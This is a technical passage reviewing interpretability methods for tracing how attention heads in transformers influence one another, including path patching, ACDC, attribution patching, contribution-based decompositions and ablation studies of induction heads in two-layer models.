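Holding the other heads fixed, as in step 2, confines the change to a direct route, but researchers differ on what counts as direct. Wang and colleagues recompute the MLPs, so their measurement of 8.10's effect on the name movers in layer 9 includes any effect that passes through the layer 8 MLP. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) freezes the MLPs as well as the other heads when patching components of LLaMA2 models. Conmy and colleagues treat each MLP as a component with its own edges. The product of two heads' matrices describes a route that bypasses the MLPs, so only the versions that exclude the MLPs measure that route.

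Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, replace the sender's output in a run on the clean prompt, let the change spread through every layer without freezing any components, and record the receiver's altered output. They then insert only that output into another clean run. The resulting score measures the sender's total effect through the receiver, including routes that pass through other heads and MLPs before reaching the receiver. Nguyen and colleagues used it to map the links between heads that help larger models choose premises and rules in logic problems. They caution that the score does not establish direct communication. It also favours pairs with influential receivers, because the sender's effect through a receiver is limited by how much that receiver affects the model's output.

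The total effect is the natural measure of whether a later head depends on an earlier one at all. The direct effect is a better test of a prediction from the matrix product, because the total effect could be large even if the product were zero.

An ablation can also separate value composition from query and key composition. Olsson and colleagues did this with pattern-preserving ablation. They ran the model normally and saved every attention pattern, then ran it again without the head in question while forcing all the other heads to use their saved patterns. Removing the head could then change what information later heads copied, but not where they attended.

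To see what this isolates, let δ_s be the change in the vector that a receiver reads at position s, and let ΔA₂ be the change in its attention. With the other factors as before, the receiver's output at q changes by

$$\sum_s A_2(q,s)\, W_{OV}^{(2)} \delta_s \;+\; \sum_s \Delta A_2(q,s)\, W_{OV}^{(2)} x_s \;+\; \sum_s \Delta A_2(q,s)\, W_{OV}^{(2)} \delta_s$$

Fixing the attention pattern leaves only the first sum, which is value composition. Subtracting the effect of a pattern-preserving ablation from the effect of an ordinary ablation estimates query and key composition together. This estimate also includes the last sum, which requires a change in both attention and values. Separating query composition from key composition requires patching only the queries or only the keys.

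An ablation that preserves attention patterns should miss most of what the inhibition heads do, because they act mainly through the name movers' queries. In other cases, it misses very little. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) replaced the model's entire internal state at a chosen point and found that freezing the attention weights preserved 0.90 of the effect.

### Searching all the edges

Path patching every edge in GPT-2 small takes 28,646 runs of the model for each pair of prompts, or about 5.7 million runs for 200 pairs. All the edges share two initial runs. Each of the 132 heads before the last layer then needs one run as the sender, to record what every later head would compute. Finally, each of the 28,512 edges needs its own run.

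Short prompts and modern hardware make this feasible for such a small model, but the computation required grows quickly with model size. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, which gives it 2.1 million edges, 74 times as many as the smaller model, and each run takes roughly 12 times as much computation. Testing each token position separately multiplies the total again.

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts from the full model and works backwards from the output. At each component, it replaces one incoming edge at a time with its value from a counterfactual prompt. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays replaced. Once a head has lost all its outgoing edges, its incoming ones no longer need testing, which saves some runs. On a task in which GPT-2 small completes a range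 of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, including edges to and from MLPs. Researchers had previously found all 68 by hand.

ACDC automates much of the work, but it still needs a run for every edge it tests. Its result for an edge also depends on which edges it has already replaced. In one case, Conmy and colleagues got different results when they changed the order of the tests.

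Gradients make a much larger saving possible. Nanda's attribution patching estimates the effect of a replacement from the slope of the metric at the unaltered activations. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. For a query edge, the estimate is

$$\sum_q \delta(q)^{\top} g(q)$$

where δ(q) is the change in the sender's output at q between the two prompts, and g(q) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the vector that the receiver uses for its query. Two forward runs give δ for every sender, and one backward pass gives g for every receiver input. Each of the 28,512 edges then needs only some multiplication and addition. For whole heads at each position of a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates that the method is about 30,000 times as fast as patching in GPT-2 XL. Nanda recommends it for generating hypotheses,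 which researchers can then test by patching.

Syed and colleagues found that edge attribution recovered the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. But on a small model that completes Python documentation, its estimates correlated only weakly with the true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. So a method can be good at finding the edges that earlier researchers identified and still be quite wrong about how much each edge matters. Syed and colleagues suggest using edge attribution to discard most edges and ACDC to test the rest.

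### Where gradients fail

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in a signal, but a replacement may change the signal a lot. The softmax makes this a serious problem for query and key edges. The slope of an attention weight α with respect to its own score is α(1 − α), which is close to zero when α is near 0 or 1.

Suppose a head gives a token an attention weight of 0.01, and replacing the sender's signal would raise that token's score by 4.6. The slope of the weight with respect to the score is 0.0099, so the linear estimate of the new weight is about 0.06, but the actual new weight is 0.50. The gradient also underestimates the effect when a signal holds an attention weight at 0.99. Lowering the score by 4.6 halves the weight, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.05, so the edge looks unimportant. *Whose Effect Is It?* gives the general rule that a small weight α becomes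 large only once the score has changed by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 here.

Gradients can also be zero because of the metric. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. It is zero for the unaltered model and can't go lower, so all its gradients at that point are zero. Syed and colleagues avoid it for this reason.

One remedy, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the clean and counterfactual inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that this helps when the gradient is close to zero at the clean input but not at the points in between. Edin and colleagues (2026) change the softmax's gradient instead. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), their method leaves the forward run unchanged but halves the attention scores when computing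 that gradient. With two tokens and an attention weight of 0.01 on one of them, this makes the slope about four times as steep.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that such local repairs cannot be enough, because most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. They estimate the leading error term from second derivatives, use it to flag unreliable estimates, and correct those. A five-step version of the correction reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. However, their evidence against local repairs comes from the curvature of individual MLP neurons. For an edge into a head's query, the rest of the network includes that head's softmax, so its saturation may well be one source of the error they measure.

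### Current standing

Researchers still judge these shortcuts against direct intervention. Zhang and Wang call activation patching the gold standard but reserve it for a short list of components because it takes so much computation. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes EAP-IG as the state of the art among approximations, citing a 2025 comparison by Mueller and colleagues. Edge pruning instead learns which edges to keep by training an on-off switch for each, with a penalty that favors keeping few of them.

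Tan and colleagues also used path patching on Qwen3-1.7B to help decide which heads should keep full attention and which could switch to a form that needs less computation. They started with the heads that directly affected the answer on retrieval tasks and traced those heads' inputs back, but found little more after two rounds. Their design kept full attention in one head out of eight and matched the long-text performance of a design that kept it in one layer out of four. This suggests that path patching identifies heads that matter in practice, although the two designs differ in architecture as well as in selection method.

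The main objection is that counterfactual prompts take effort to design and that different choices can lead to different circuits for the same task, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Patching*. They instead look for directions that the model's gradients share across paraphrases of a prompt. On the IOI task, the ten heads their method ranked highest all belonged to the published circuit. But the method ranks components rather than the edges between them, and the circuit that confirms its ranking came from path patching.

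### What a positive result establishes

The experiments support the causal claim that, on prompts from the IOI templates, replacing head 8.10's contribution to the name movers' queries with its contribution on three-name prompts lowers the average logit difference between the two names. Changing the set of prompts, the replacement or the metric could change the result.

The choice of prompts matters because heads can behave differently on text that looks similar. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats the other name, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two sentences about John and Mary. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on ordinary IOI prompts. The inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", although nothing in their behaviour on the original prompts suggested they would. The measured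 links may still be present in such sentences, but another experiment would be needed to show this.

The choice of metric determines which effects an intervention detects. A signal that raises the scores of both names equally doesn't change the logit difference, however strongly it affects the model's other predictions. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC preserve the logit difference, it failed to recover the negative name movers, because removing a head that lowers the right answer's score doesn't reduce the logit difference. With KL divergence as the metric, ACDC found these heads only at very small thresholds.

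Averaging can also hide effects, because the mean change is zero if a link raises the logit difference on half of the prompts and lowers it by the same amount on the rest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore recommend metrics that cannot cancel this way, such as the average KL divergence. Even then, a null result is weaker evidence than a positive one, since backup heads can make up for the loss of a signal the model normally uses.

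## The case for combining the weights with a model's activations

Path patching may find no effect on an edge because the sender wrote nothing that the receiver reads, or because it wrote a strong signal that is the same on both prompts or that another head duplicates. A composition score can't distinguish these cases, because it contains no information about the prompt. Some researchers therefore evaluate the whole contribution formula on a given text.

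One run of the model supplies everything the formula needs. The result, an activation-conditioned score, is in the same units as the receiver's attention score and requires no counterfactual prompt. It is also part of a complete account of that attention score. Each vector in the residual stream is a sum of what earlier components wrote, so the attention score is a sum too:

$$\text{score}(q,s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}} \sum_c x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, o_c(s)$$

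Here o_c(s) is the vector that component c wrote at position s. The components include the heads, the MLPs and the token embeddings. The terms add up exactly to the score when biases are absorbed and each layer normalisation divisor is held at its value in the run. Splitting x_q instead of x_s gives the query-side version. With interventions, by contrast, the effects of altering edges one at a time generally do not add up to the effect of altering them together.

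### Sparse attention decomposition

The sum has too many terms to be useful as it stands. Franco and Crovella computed the contributions of earlier heads to name movers 9.9 and 10.0 at the last token of IOI prompts. Many heads contributed a lot, and the inhibition heads did not stand out.

Their remedy is to break the receiver's QK matrix into its 64 singular components, which splits the score in a second way:

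$$\text{score}(q,s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}} \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (x_q \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

A term is large and positive only if the vector at q has a substantial component along u_k and the vector at s has a matching component along v_k. Franco and Crovella found that a few terms are usually large and positive while the rest roughly cancel. They discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. For example, if the terms were 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, they would discard the last four, which sum to −1, and keep 9 and 6. They usually keep 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only two or three.

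The number of directions a head uses fits its function. Over 256 IOI prompts, inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six directions, and previous-token head 4.11 mainly used one. Duplicate token head 3.0 used many, as expected of a head that has to compare whole tokens. A head uses completely different directions when it attends strongly to a token than when it does not. The decomposed composition score cannot reflect this difference because it ranks directions the same way for all inputs.

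To trace a head's inputs, Franco and Crovella project what each earlier head wrote onto the directions they kept, and weight each direction by the square root of its singular value. With this filter, head 8.6 stood out among the inputs to both name movers, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 also stood out for head 9.9. The measure does not fully follow the contribution formula, because it uses the vector at the other token to choose the directions but not to weight them.

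Franco and Crovella then traced backwards from name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. At each step they kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied at least 70 per cent of the total contribution, and they followed only heads that put more than half their attention on one token. The most frequent edges connected 21 heads, 11 of which belong to the IOI circuit, giving a precision of 0.52. The recall is 0.69, measured against the 16 of the circuit's 26 heads that could have appeared in a trace from these starting points.

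The ten extra heads may not be errors, because the published circuit is incomplete. Head 2.8, which Wang and colleagues did not discuss, attends to the verb and sends signals to heads 4.11 and 8.6. Removing those signals affected the model's performance on the task.

Franco and Crovella also ablated individual edges by removing only the part of the sender's output that lay along the directions they had kept. This barely changed the receiver's input, with a cosine similarity generally above 0.999 between the vectors before and after. Yet removing that part lowered the logit difference for almost every edge they tested, and doubling it raised the difference.

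### What a head's attention depends on

Even when an earlier component contributes heavily to a head's attention, the head might have attended to the same token without it. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) addresses this by searching for the components that the attention depended on. When a head attends from token q to token s, the method looks for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to s if those components had not written to that subspace.

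The softmax makes the problem difficult, because the attention weight on s depends on the scores of all the other positions. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, replace the weight with a linear quantity called relative attention:

$$r(q,s) = \text{score}(q,s) - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq s} \text{score}(q,j)$$

where n is the number of positions the head can attend to. Because it is linear, they can divide it among singular directions and then among components, and keep the smallest sets that add up to the total.

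If the relative attention r is zero or negative, the weight on s is at most 1/n, which is what s would get if the head spread its attention evenly. This is because the softmax exponentiates the scores, and the average of the exponentiated scores is never less than the exponential of the average score. Removing contributions that add up to r therefore guarantees that s gets no more than an even share of the attention.

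The reverse does not hold. Suppose a head can attend to ten positions, with scores of 4, 7 and eight zeros. The position with a score of 4 gets an attention weight of 0.047, less than half an even share, but its relative attention is 3.2. Reducing this relative attention to zero would remove contributions that made little difference to where the head attended.

The method found small subspaces, and its circuits matched the published ones about as well as circuits from patching-based searches did. It also identified signals that make heads attend to the first token, which they often do when there is nothing useful to copy. The 2024 traces had excluded these cases.

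Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, report that the linear substitute let in spurious components, and that choosing the subspace and the components separately made the signals broader than necessary. Their revised method, ACC++, works on the actual attention weight:

1. Pair every earlier component with every singular direction of the receiver's QK matrix.
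2. Estimate how much each pair adds to the attention weight, using gradients averaged over a path from zero scores to the actual ones.
3. Remove the pairs in order of this estimate, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

On the key side, they remove a pair's signal at every position, so the scores of the competing tokens change as well.

The resulting graphs are much smaller on the IOI task, where the average number of edges fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Agreement with published circuits was similar. Part of the reduction may come from an easier stopping rule, because the IOI threshold was 2.5/n, whereas reducing relative attention to zero brings the attention weight down to 1/n or less. Most of the remaining signals use only one singular direction.

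The vectors also make it possible to handle models that rotate queries and keys to encode position. Franco and colleagues apply an equivalent transformation to the vectors, which leaves one fixed QK matrix per head.

The signals can differ even when the heads are the same. In GPT-2 small, the signals that head 9.9 received at the last token pointed in partly opposite directions depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the prompt. When it came second, as "Mary" does in the example, several heads marked it with a signal that an automated procedure described as "second item in a parallel pair". A language model wrote and judged these descriptions, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. The difference between the signals does not depend on the descriptions. A score based only on the weights could not have revealed it, because the weights are the same for both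 orders.

### UNPACK: edge scores and backward credit

Chen and colleagues use the contributions to score edges between whole components. In their method, UNPACK, the score of an edge into an attention head is the standard deviation of the sender's key-side contributions across positions:

$$\text{edge score} = \operatorname{std}_s \left[ \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}}\; x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, o_1(s) \right]$$

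where o₁(s) is what the sender wrote at s. The standard deviation is a sensible choice because it gives a score of zero to a sender that raises every position equally.

However, the edge score does not depend on what the other components contributed. Suppose a sender raises the attention score of one position out of ten by 2 and leaves the other nine unchanged, which gives an edge score of 0.6. If that position would otherwise have had an attention weight of 0.5, the weight rises to 0.88. If it would have had a weight of 0.001, the weight rises only to 0.007, but the edge score is still 0.6.

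Chen and colleagues tested the scores with the attention-layer version of the knockouts described earlier. For each component they knocked out, they compared the rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) with the component's edge scores summed over all later heads. The table gives the rank correlations for five Pythia models.

| Model | Knockouts | Mean correlation within layers | Correlation across all layers |
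|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 56 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Pythia 410M | 116 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 116 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 156 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 156 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The comparison within layers is stricter, because components in the same layer have the same possible receivers. But Chen and colleagues tested only five components per layer, so each correlation they averaged was computed from five points. They also chose components spread across the range of scores, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random choice would.

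More importantly for head pairs, each knockout cut a component off from all later attention, not from one receiver. The results show that the summed scores help predict how much later attention depends on a component, but they leave open whether the scores identify which later heads depend on it. A component that writes long vectors will tend to have high scores with every receiver and to cause damage when removed, so some of the correlation may reflect the size of its output.

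UNPACK also traces how components combine to produce a prediction, by passing credit backwards:

1. Give each component credit equal to its direct contribution to the logit or logit difference.
2. Divide a head's credit among the positions it attends to, according to how much each supplied to the output.
3. Split each position's share into equal thirds for the query, key and value, and divide each third among earlier components in proportion to what they contributed to that input.
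4. Repeat with those components until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

Dividing by the total can inflate the shares of credit when contributions have opposite signs. If two components contribute 5 and −4, the total is 1, so they would get 5 and −4 times the available credit. Chen and colleagues therefore never divide by less than 80 per cent of the sum of the contributions' absolute values, which is 7.2 here and gives shares of 0.69 and −0.56. Without a minimum divisor, the method's scores for input tokens were little better than chance in one test. A wide range of minimums worked about equally well.

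Splitting the credit equally among query, key and value is an assumption, so the credit can't show which of the three matters most to a head. It can only rank components that feed the same input.

### UNPACK on the IOI task

Chen and colleagues checked these rankings against the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. For 100 prompts, they traced credit back from a receiver and ranked the earlier heads that fed each of its inputs. The table shows the median rank of the highest-ranked head from the class that Wang and colleagues had identified by path patching, first without and then with the heads in layer 0.

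| Receiver input | Expected senders | Found | Median rank without layer 0 | Median rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers' queries | Inhibition | 100% | 1 | 3 |
| Inhibition heads' values | Duplicate token | 95% (100% with layer 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Inhibition heads' values | Induction | 96% | 2 | 5 |
| Induction heads' keys | Previous token | 98% | 3 | 7 |

An inhibition head appeared among the inputs to the name movers' queries in every case, and the highest-ranked one had a median rank of 1 once layer 0 was excluded. For the name movers' keys, an inhibition head appeared in only 48 per cent of cases, and the corresponding median rank was 10. UNPACK therefore recovered both the kind of composition and the classes of heads involved, without using a counterfactual prompt.

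The results for layer 0 complicate this success. Head 0.1 supplied 13.1 per cent of the credit reaching the name movers on IOI prompts, and 16.7 per cent when Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on prompts with three different names. The share from inhibition head 8.6 fell from 1.5 to 0.6 per cent between the same two sets of prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the layer 0 heads act like a bias, contributing about the same amount whatever the task.

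The credit rule may be partly responsible. It divides a position's attention score among components without comparing that position with the others, so a component that raises all the scores equally still gets credit, even though its edge score would be zero.

A head that receives equal credit on both kinds of prompt may still do different things on each, since different vectors can receive the same credit. Treating everything in layer 0 as a bias would discard heads 0.1 and 0.10, duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit that path patching showed to matter.

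### Interactions between learned features

The same expansion works for units smaller than a head's whole output. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) train sparse autoencoders, which approximate each vector in the residual stream as a sum of a few learned features. They can then write an attention score as a sum over pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position, plus terms for biases and the autoencoder's reconstruction error. They call the terms QK attributions.

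They applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads had high attention scores when the features for the stated colour matched those for "banana", and other heads had high scores when the features did not match. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries shifted their attention and changed the answer to "No".

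In another example, the model completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues prevented this by removing a feature for the names of aunts and uncles from the relevant heads' keys, but they had to alter roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads, which suggests that later heads normally compensate for the removal.

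A list of large feature pairs shows what raised one position's score, but not why that position scored higher than the others. Kamath and colleagues can also compute the terms for the competing positions, but they have to search them by hand for the important ones.

### Contribution and causal effect

The main objection to all these methods is that a component can contribute a great deal without being necessary. Name mover 9.6 is a strong example. When Franco and Crovella removed the traced signals from its input at the last token, its attention scores fell, as the contributions predicted. But the logit difference rose, and doubling the signals lowered it. The trace correctly identified what drove the head's attention, but it would have been misleading about whether that attention helped with the task.

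Franco and Crovella's later methods answer part of the objection by making a narrower causal claim. ACC++ establishes that a head's attention weight would fall below the threshold if certain signals were missing from its input and everything else stayed the same. Recomputing that head's softmax is enough to check this claim. Franco and colleagues use ablation to test separately whether the attention affects the model's output. On the IOI task, altering the identified signals changed performance more than altering random ones.

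Chen and colleagues accept the objection and present contribution as a complement to intervention. They argue that their scores still have a definite meaning because the scores follow from stated assumptions about how transformers work. They also propose a way to distinguish task-dependent credit from bias-like credit: only task-dependent credit should fall when the task is absent.

This explains much of the disagreement over layer 0. A contribution score includes signals that are the same on both prompts, which path patching leaves out. Such a signal may still be essential to the model, so neither result is wrong. But the comparison requires a matched control prompt, and one of the method's main advantages is not needing one. Chen and colleagues had no such control for the task of completing a range of years, so they could not separate credit for signals shared by both prompts from credit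 for signals that differ.

Even credit that depends on the task may not reflect a causal effect. Duplicate token head 3.0 ranked first among the heads above layer 0 that fed the induction heads' queries, and it appeared in every case. Its share of the credit reaching the induction heads fell from 5.6 to 0.5 per cent when no name repeated, so it passes Chen and colleagues' test. Yet Wang and colleagues found no head with a significant effect through those queries. Head 3.0 may raise the induction heads' scores at many positions together, which would give it credit without changing their attention much, or other heads may compensate for the loss of its signal. Measuring how its contributions are spread across positions would help decide between these explanations, but Chen and colleagues define their edge score only for keys.

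## Two-layer models and induction heads: does ablation confirm the high scores?

Weight scores are most likely to predict causal links in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, because every link between heads runs directly from the first layer to the second. The most studied link, from a previous-token head to the keys of an induction head, often forms in such models and has the same function on any text that repeats itself. The composition score was first tried on such a model, and several researchers have since tested the same link in other ways.

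### Scores and ablation in the 2021 model

Elhage and colleagues scored composition between every first-layer head and every second-layer head. The only scores that stood out were for key composition with one first-layer head, which mainly attends to the previous token and, to a lesser extent, to the current token and the one two back. The second-layer heads with high scores were induction heads. They behaved as expected even on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

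Heads with high key scores therefore behaved as predicted. The positive eigenvalues described earlier are further evidence. Elhage and colleagues argue that this evidence is not circular, even though it comes from the same matrix products that drew their attention to these heads. That seems right, but the eigenvalues show only what the products would do to a signal. Elhage and colleagues did not remove the previous-token head's signal from the induction heads' keys to test its effect.

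What they did ablate was value composition, where the scores were low. They measured the effect of all these weak links at once:

1. Run the model and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add nothing to the residual stream.
3. Run it a third time with the same patterns, adding the outputs saved in step 2. The second-layer heads computed those outputs without the first layer's contribution, so this run includes what each head does individually but no value composition.
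4. Compare the loss, which measures prediction error, with that of the normal model.

The difference was small, in line with the low scores. But every run used the intact model's attention patterns, so the induction heads attended to the same positions as before. Elhage and colleagues stress that the result has no bearing on query or key composition. In 2021, ablation had therefore confirmed a set of low scores, while the evidence for the high scores came from the weights and from how the heads behaved.

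### What the software bug measured

The bug in their scoring software, which reordered the factors of each product, makes this early agreement harder to interpret. For key composition, the intended quantity and one of the two that the software may have computed instead are

$$\lVert W_Q^{(2)\top} W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)} \rVert_F \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)} W_Q^{(2)\top} \rVert_F$$

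The second expression multiplies the sender's value matrix by the receiver's query matrix, so it is sensitive to whether the two heads read the same directions, the sender when it copies a token and the receiver when it forms its query. An induction head needs this overlap because it compares the current token with a token that the sender copied.

The order can change the norm substantially. Suppose each of the four matrices has 64 singular values of 1, and the receiver's keys read exactly what the sender writes. The intended norm is then 8, whatever the sender's value matrix and the receiver's query matrix read. The reordered norm is also 8 if those two matrices read the same subspace, but it is about 2.3 if their subspaces are unrelated and 0 if they are perpendicular. The original diagram could therefore have omitted a perfect channel that served some purpose other than matching tokens.

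Elhage and colleagues similarly say that the mistaken quantity responded very strongly to induction and filtered out other kinds of composition. The link to the previous-token head is just as prominent in the corrected diagram, but other links appear too. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also have high scores with a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits Elhage and colleagues' observation that induction heads in other models often match more than one preceding token. Nobody has reported ablating the additional link in this model.

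The central finding still holds. So do the eigenvalue evidence, which the reordering did not affect, and the ablation result, which did not use the scores. But the claim that the model has significant composition with only one first-layer head no longer holds. The match between low value scores and a small ablation effect is also somewhat weaker evidence, because the same error affected the value scores. They partly measured whether the sender reads from where the receiver writes, which has nothing to do with whether the sender can influence the receiver.

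### Replacing the previous-token head with an ideal one

Adam Scherlis reported a 2022 replication by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. In its two-layer attention-only models, the researchers reliably found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. To test their understanding of each head, they replaced its attention scores with an idealised version and compared the resulting rise in loss with the rise from ablating the head.

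An exact previous-token pattern for the first-layer head recovered 99 per cent of the loss difference, so attending to the previous token accounts for almost all that is useful in where the head attends. For the induction head, the simplest rule was to attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current one, or to the first token in the text if there was none. This recovered about 65 per cent. Adding matches of two consecutive tokens recovered another 10 per cent, which leaves about a quarter unexplained.

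Scherlis also described how the previous-token head copies token information into a new subspace and how the induction head's QK matrix translates it back into the usual form for comparison. Key composition with the previous-token head dominates that matrix's behaviour.

This is stronger causal evidence than the 2021 work provides, because the researchers changed the model's attention and measured the loss. It confirms what the sender does and that the loss depends on it. However, the sender's output can also reach other second-layer heads and the final prediction, so the 99 per cent does not measure the effect of one edge. The figure would be the same whether the sender helped through one induction head or several.

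### Ablating individual pairs

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained a two-layer attention-only network with eight heads per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Each input consists of an image of a handwritten character, its label, a second character, its label, and then one of the two characters again. The network must give the repeated character's label. Labels change at random from one input to the next, so memorising them does not help.

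The trained network reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among all five possible labels and 50 per cent for guessing between the two labels in the sequence. The network's previous-token heads copy each character into the position of the label that follows it. At the final character, the induction heads find the matching label and copy it to the output.

Singh and colleagues first checked whether the first-layer heads contribute to the output directly. They removed those heads' outputs while giving the second layer its normal attention patterns and values. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. Nearly all of a first-layer head's influence therefore passes through second-layer heads, which makes this setting unusually well suited to studying head pairs.

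They then used two complementary ablations. The first, the pattern-preserving ablation described earlier, lets only value composition change. The second keeps the second-layer values from the normal run and lets the queries and keys change, to test whether first-layer heads determine where the second layer attends. The table shows the network's accuracy after each ablation.

| First-layer heads removed | Second-layer patterns preserved | Second-layer values preserved |
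|---|---|---|
| All eight | 55% | 11% |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The three heads that attend to the previous token (1, 2 and 5) matter for the second layer's attention but hardly at all for its values, and the reverse is true of the other five. Value composition is clearly important in this network, unlike in the 2021 model, so its small role there is not a general property of two-layer models.

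In the first column, with patterns preserved, removing five heads did more damage than removing all eight, so the effects of these heads on the values are not additive. Singh and colleagues suggest that the previous-token heads sometimes interfere with the second layer's values. The other five heads may normally outweigh this interference.

To find out which first-layer head affects which second-layer head, Singh and colleagues kept one second-layer head active at a time and ablated the other seven. When they removed first-layer heads one at a time, only head 2 seemed to strongly affect where the remaining second-layer head attended. They suspected that heads 1 and 5 were compensating for each other or for head 2, so they then removed every first-layer head except one. This gave 64 combinations with one active head in each layer, and they measured the accuracy of each pair on its own.

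With values preserved, six pairs stood out:

| First-layer head | Second-layer heads it could guide | Key-score links that Singh and colleagues single out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | none |
| 2 | 1, 2 and 3 | to heads 1 and 3 |
| 5 | 1 and 3 | none |

The strongest pair, from first-layer head 2 to second-layer head 3, reached 90 per cent accuracy. Head 3 reached 98 per cent when it could use the whole first layer. When attention patterns were preserved instead, first-layer head 6 was the most important source of value composition.

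The composition scores agreed with the ablations on the main points. Head 2 stood out for keys, and head 6 stood out for values, with second-layer head 3 as the receiver. The weights alone were enough to identify the most important sender of each kind. But Singh and colleagues found the scores much noisier overall and harder to interpret than the ablations. None of the links they single out in the key scores comes from head 1 or head 5, although either head could guide an induction head on its own.

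The scores agree better with the first ablation than with the second. Removing one head at a time also identified head 2 and missed the other two. If Singh and colleagues had stopped there, they might have concluded that the weights and the ablations largely agreed. They found the additional links only when they tested which pairs were sufficient instead of which heads were necessary.

Singh and colleagues compared the two sets of results only by eye, for one trained network, and do not give a correlation or count the false alarms. The 90 per cent figure measures what a pair can do when seven other heads in each layer are silent and the surviving second-layer head still has its normal values. It does not measure how much the pair contributes when the whole network is working.

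### Why the scores were noisy

Part of the explanation may be the version of the score. Singh and colleagues used only the sender's output matrix and the receiver's key or value matrix:

$$\frac{\lVert W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_K^{(2)} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_O^{(1)} \rVert_F}$$

This formula leaves out what the sender reads and what the receiver's query looks for. A first-layer head can get a high score by writing into the directions that an induction head's keys use, even if what it writes doesn't help match characters. The reordered formula of 2021 would have screened out many such links by accident, which may be why the original diagram looked so clean. But using the full QK and OV matrices might not have solved the problem, because in the example above the intended score was the same whether or not the two ends matched.

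The network's small size is another likely cause. If its heads have 8 dimensions each, as is usual for eight heads and a 64-dimensional stream, unrelated heads should score about 0.125. By Yamagiwa and colleagues' approximation for random subspaces, these scores would typically vary by about 8 per cent of that value, compared with 1 per cent in GPT-2 small. The highest of 64 unrelated pairs would then be nearly 20 per cent above the average by chance. Even a pair with perfectly aligned subspaces and equal singular values would score only 0.35, so a moderate link would be hard to distinguish from an unrelated pair.

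A separate experiment suggests that the overlaps are real. Singh and colleagues trained a new second layer on top of a finished, frozen first layer. The new layer learned much faster when the first layer came from a network with the same random starting weights than when the starting weights differed, although all the finished first layers contained working previous-token heads. The second layer evidently has to read the directions in which the first layer wrote its information to the stream, and a weight score tries to measure this alignment. The result also suggests that the starting weights help determine which directions a pair of heads uses.

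### The projection kernel in a two-layer model

Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the 2021 experiment on a different two-layer attention-only model, included with TransformerLens. They used both the composition score and their projection kernel, which compares subspaces and ignores the singular values. To decide which links to expect, they scored the heads by their behaviour and kept the two strongest previous-token heads from the first layer and the two strongest induction heads from the second.

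The kernel for keys was large for exactly two pairs, which linked each of the previous-token heads to the stronger induction head. The composition score was large for only one of these pairs and relatively high for many other pairs. Yamagiwa and colleagues conclude that the kernel captures the relationship more clearly.

The pair that scored high on the kernel and low on the composition score is the most interesting part of this result, because it shows that the choice of measure can hide a link. The cleaner appearance of the kernel diagram is less convincing. The kernel sums squared cosines, while the composition score takes a square root at the end, so the kernel exaggerates contrasts and its diagram would look much tidier. When all the singular values are equal, two heads of the size used in GPT-2 small that share all 64 directions have a kernel 12 times the random level, but a composition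 score only 3.5 times that level. It would be fairer to compare the composition score with the square root of the kernel.

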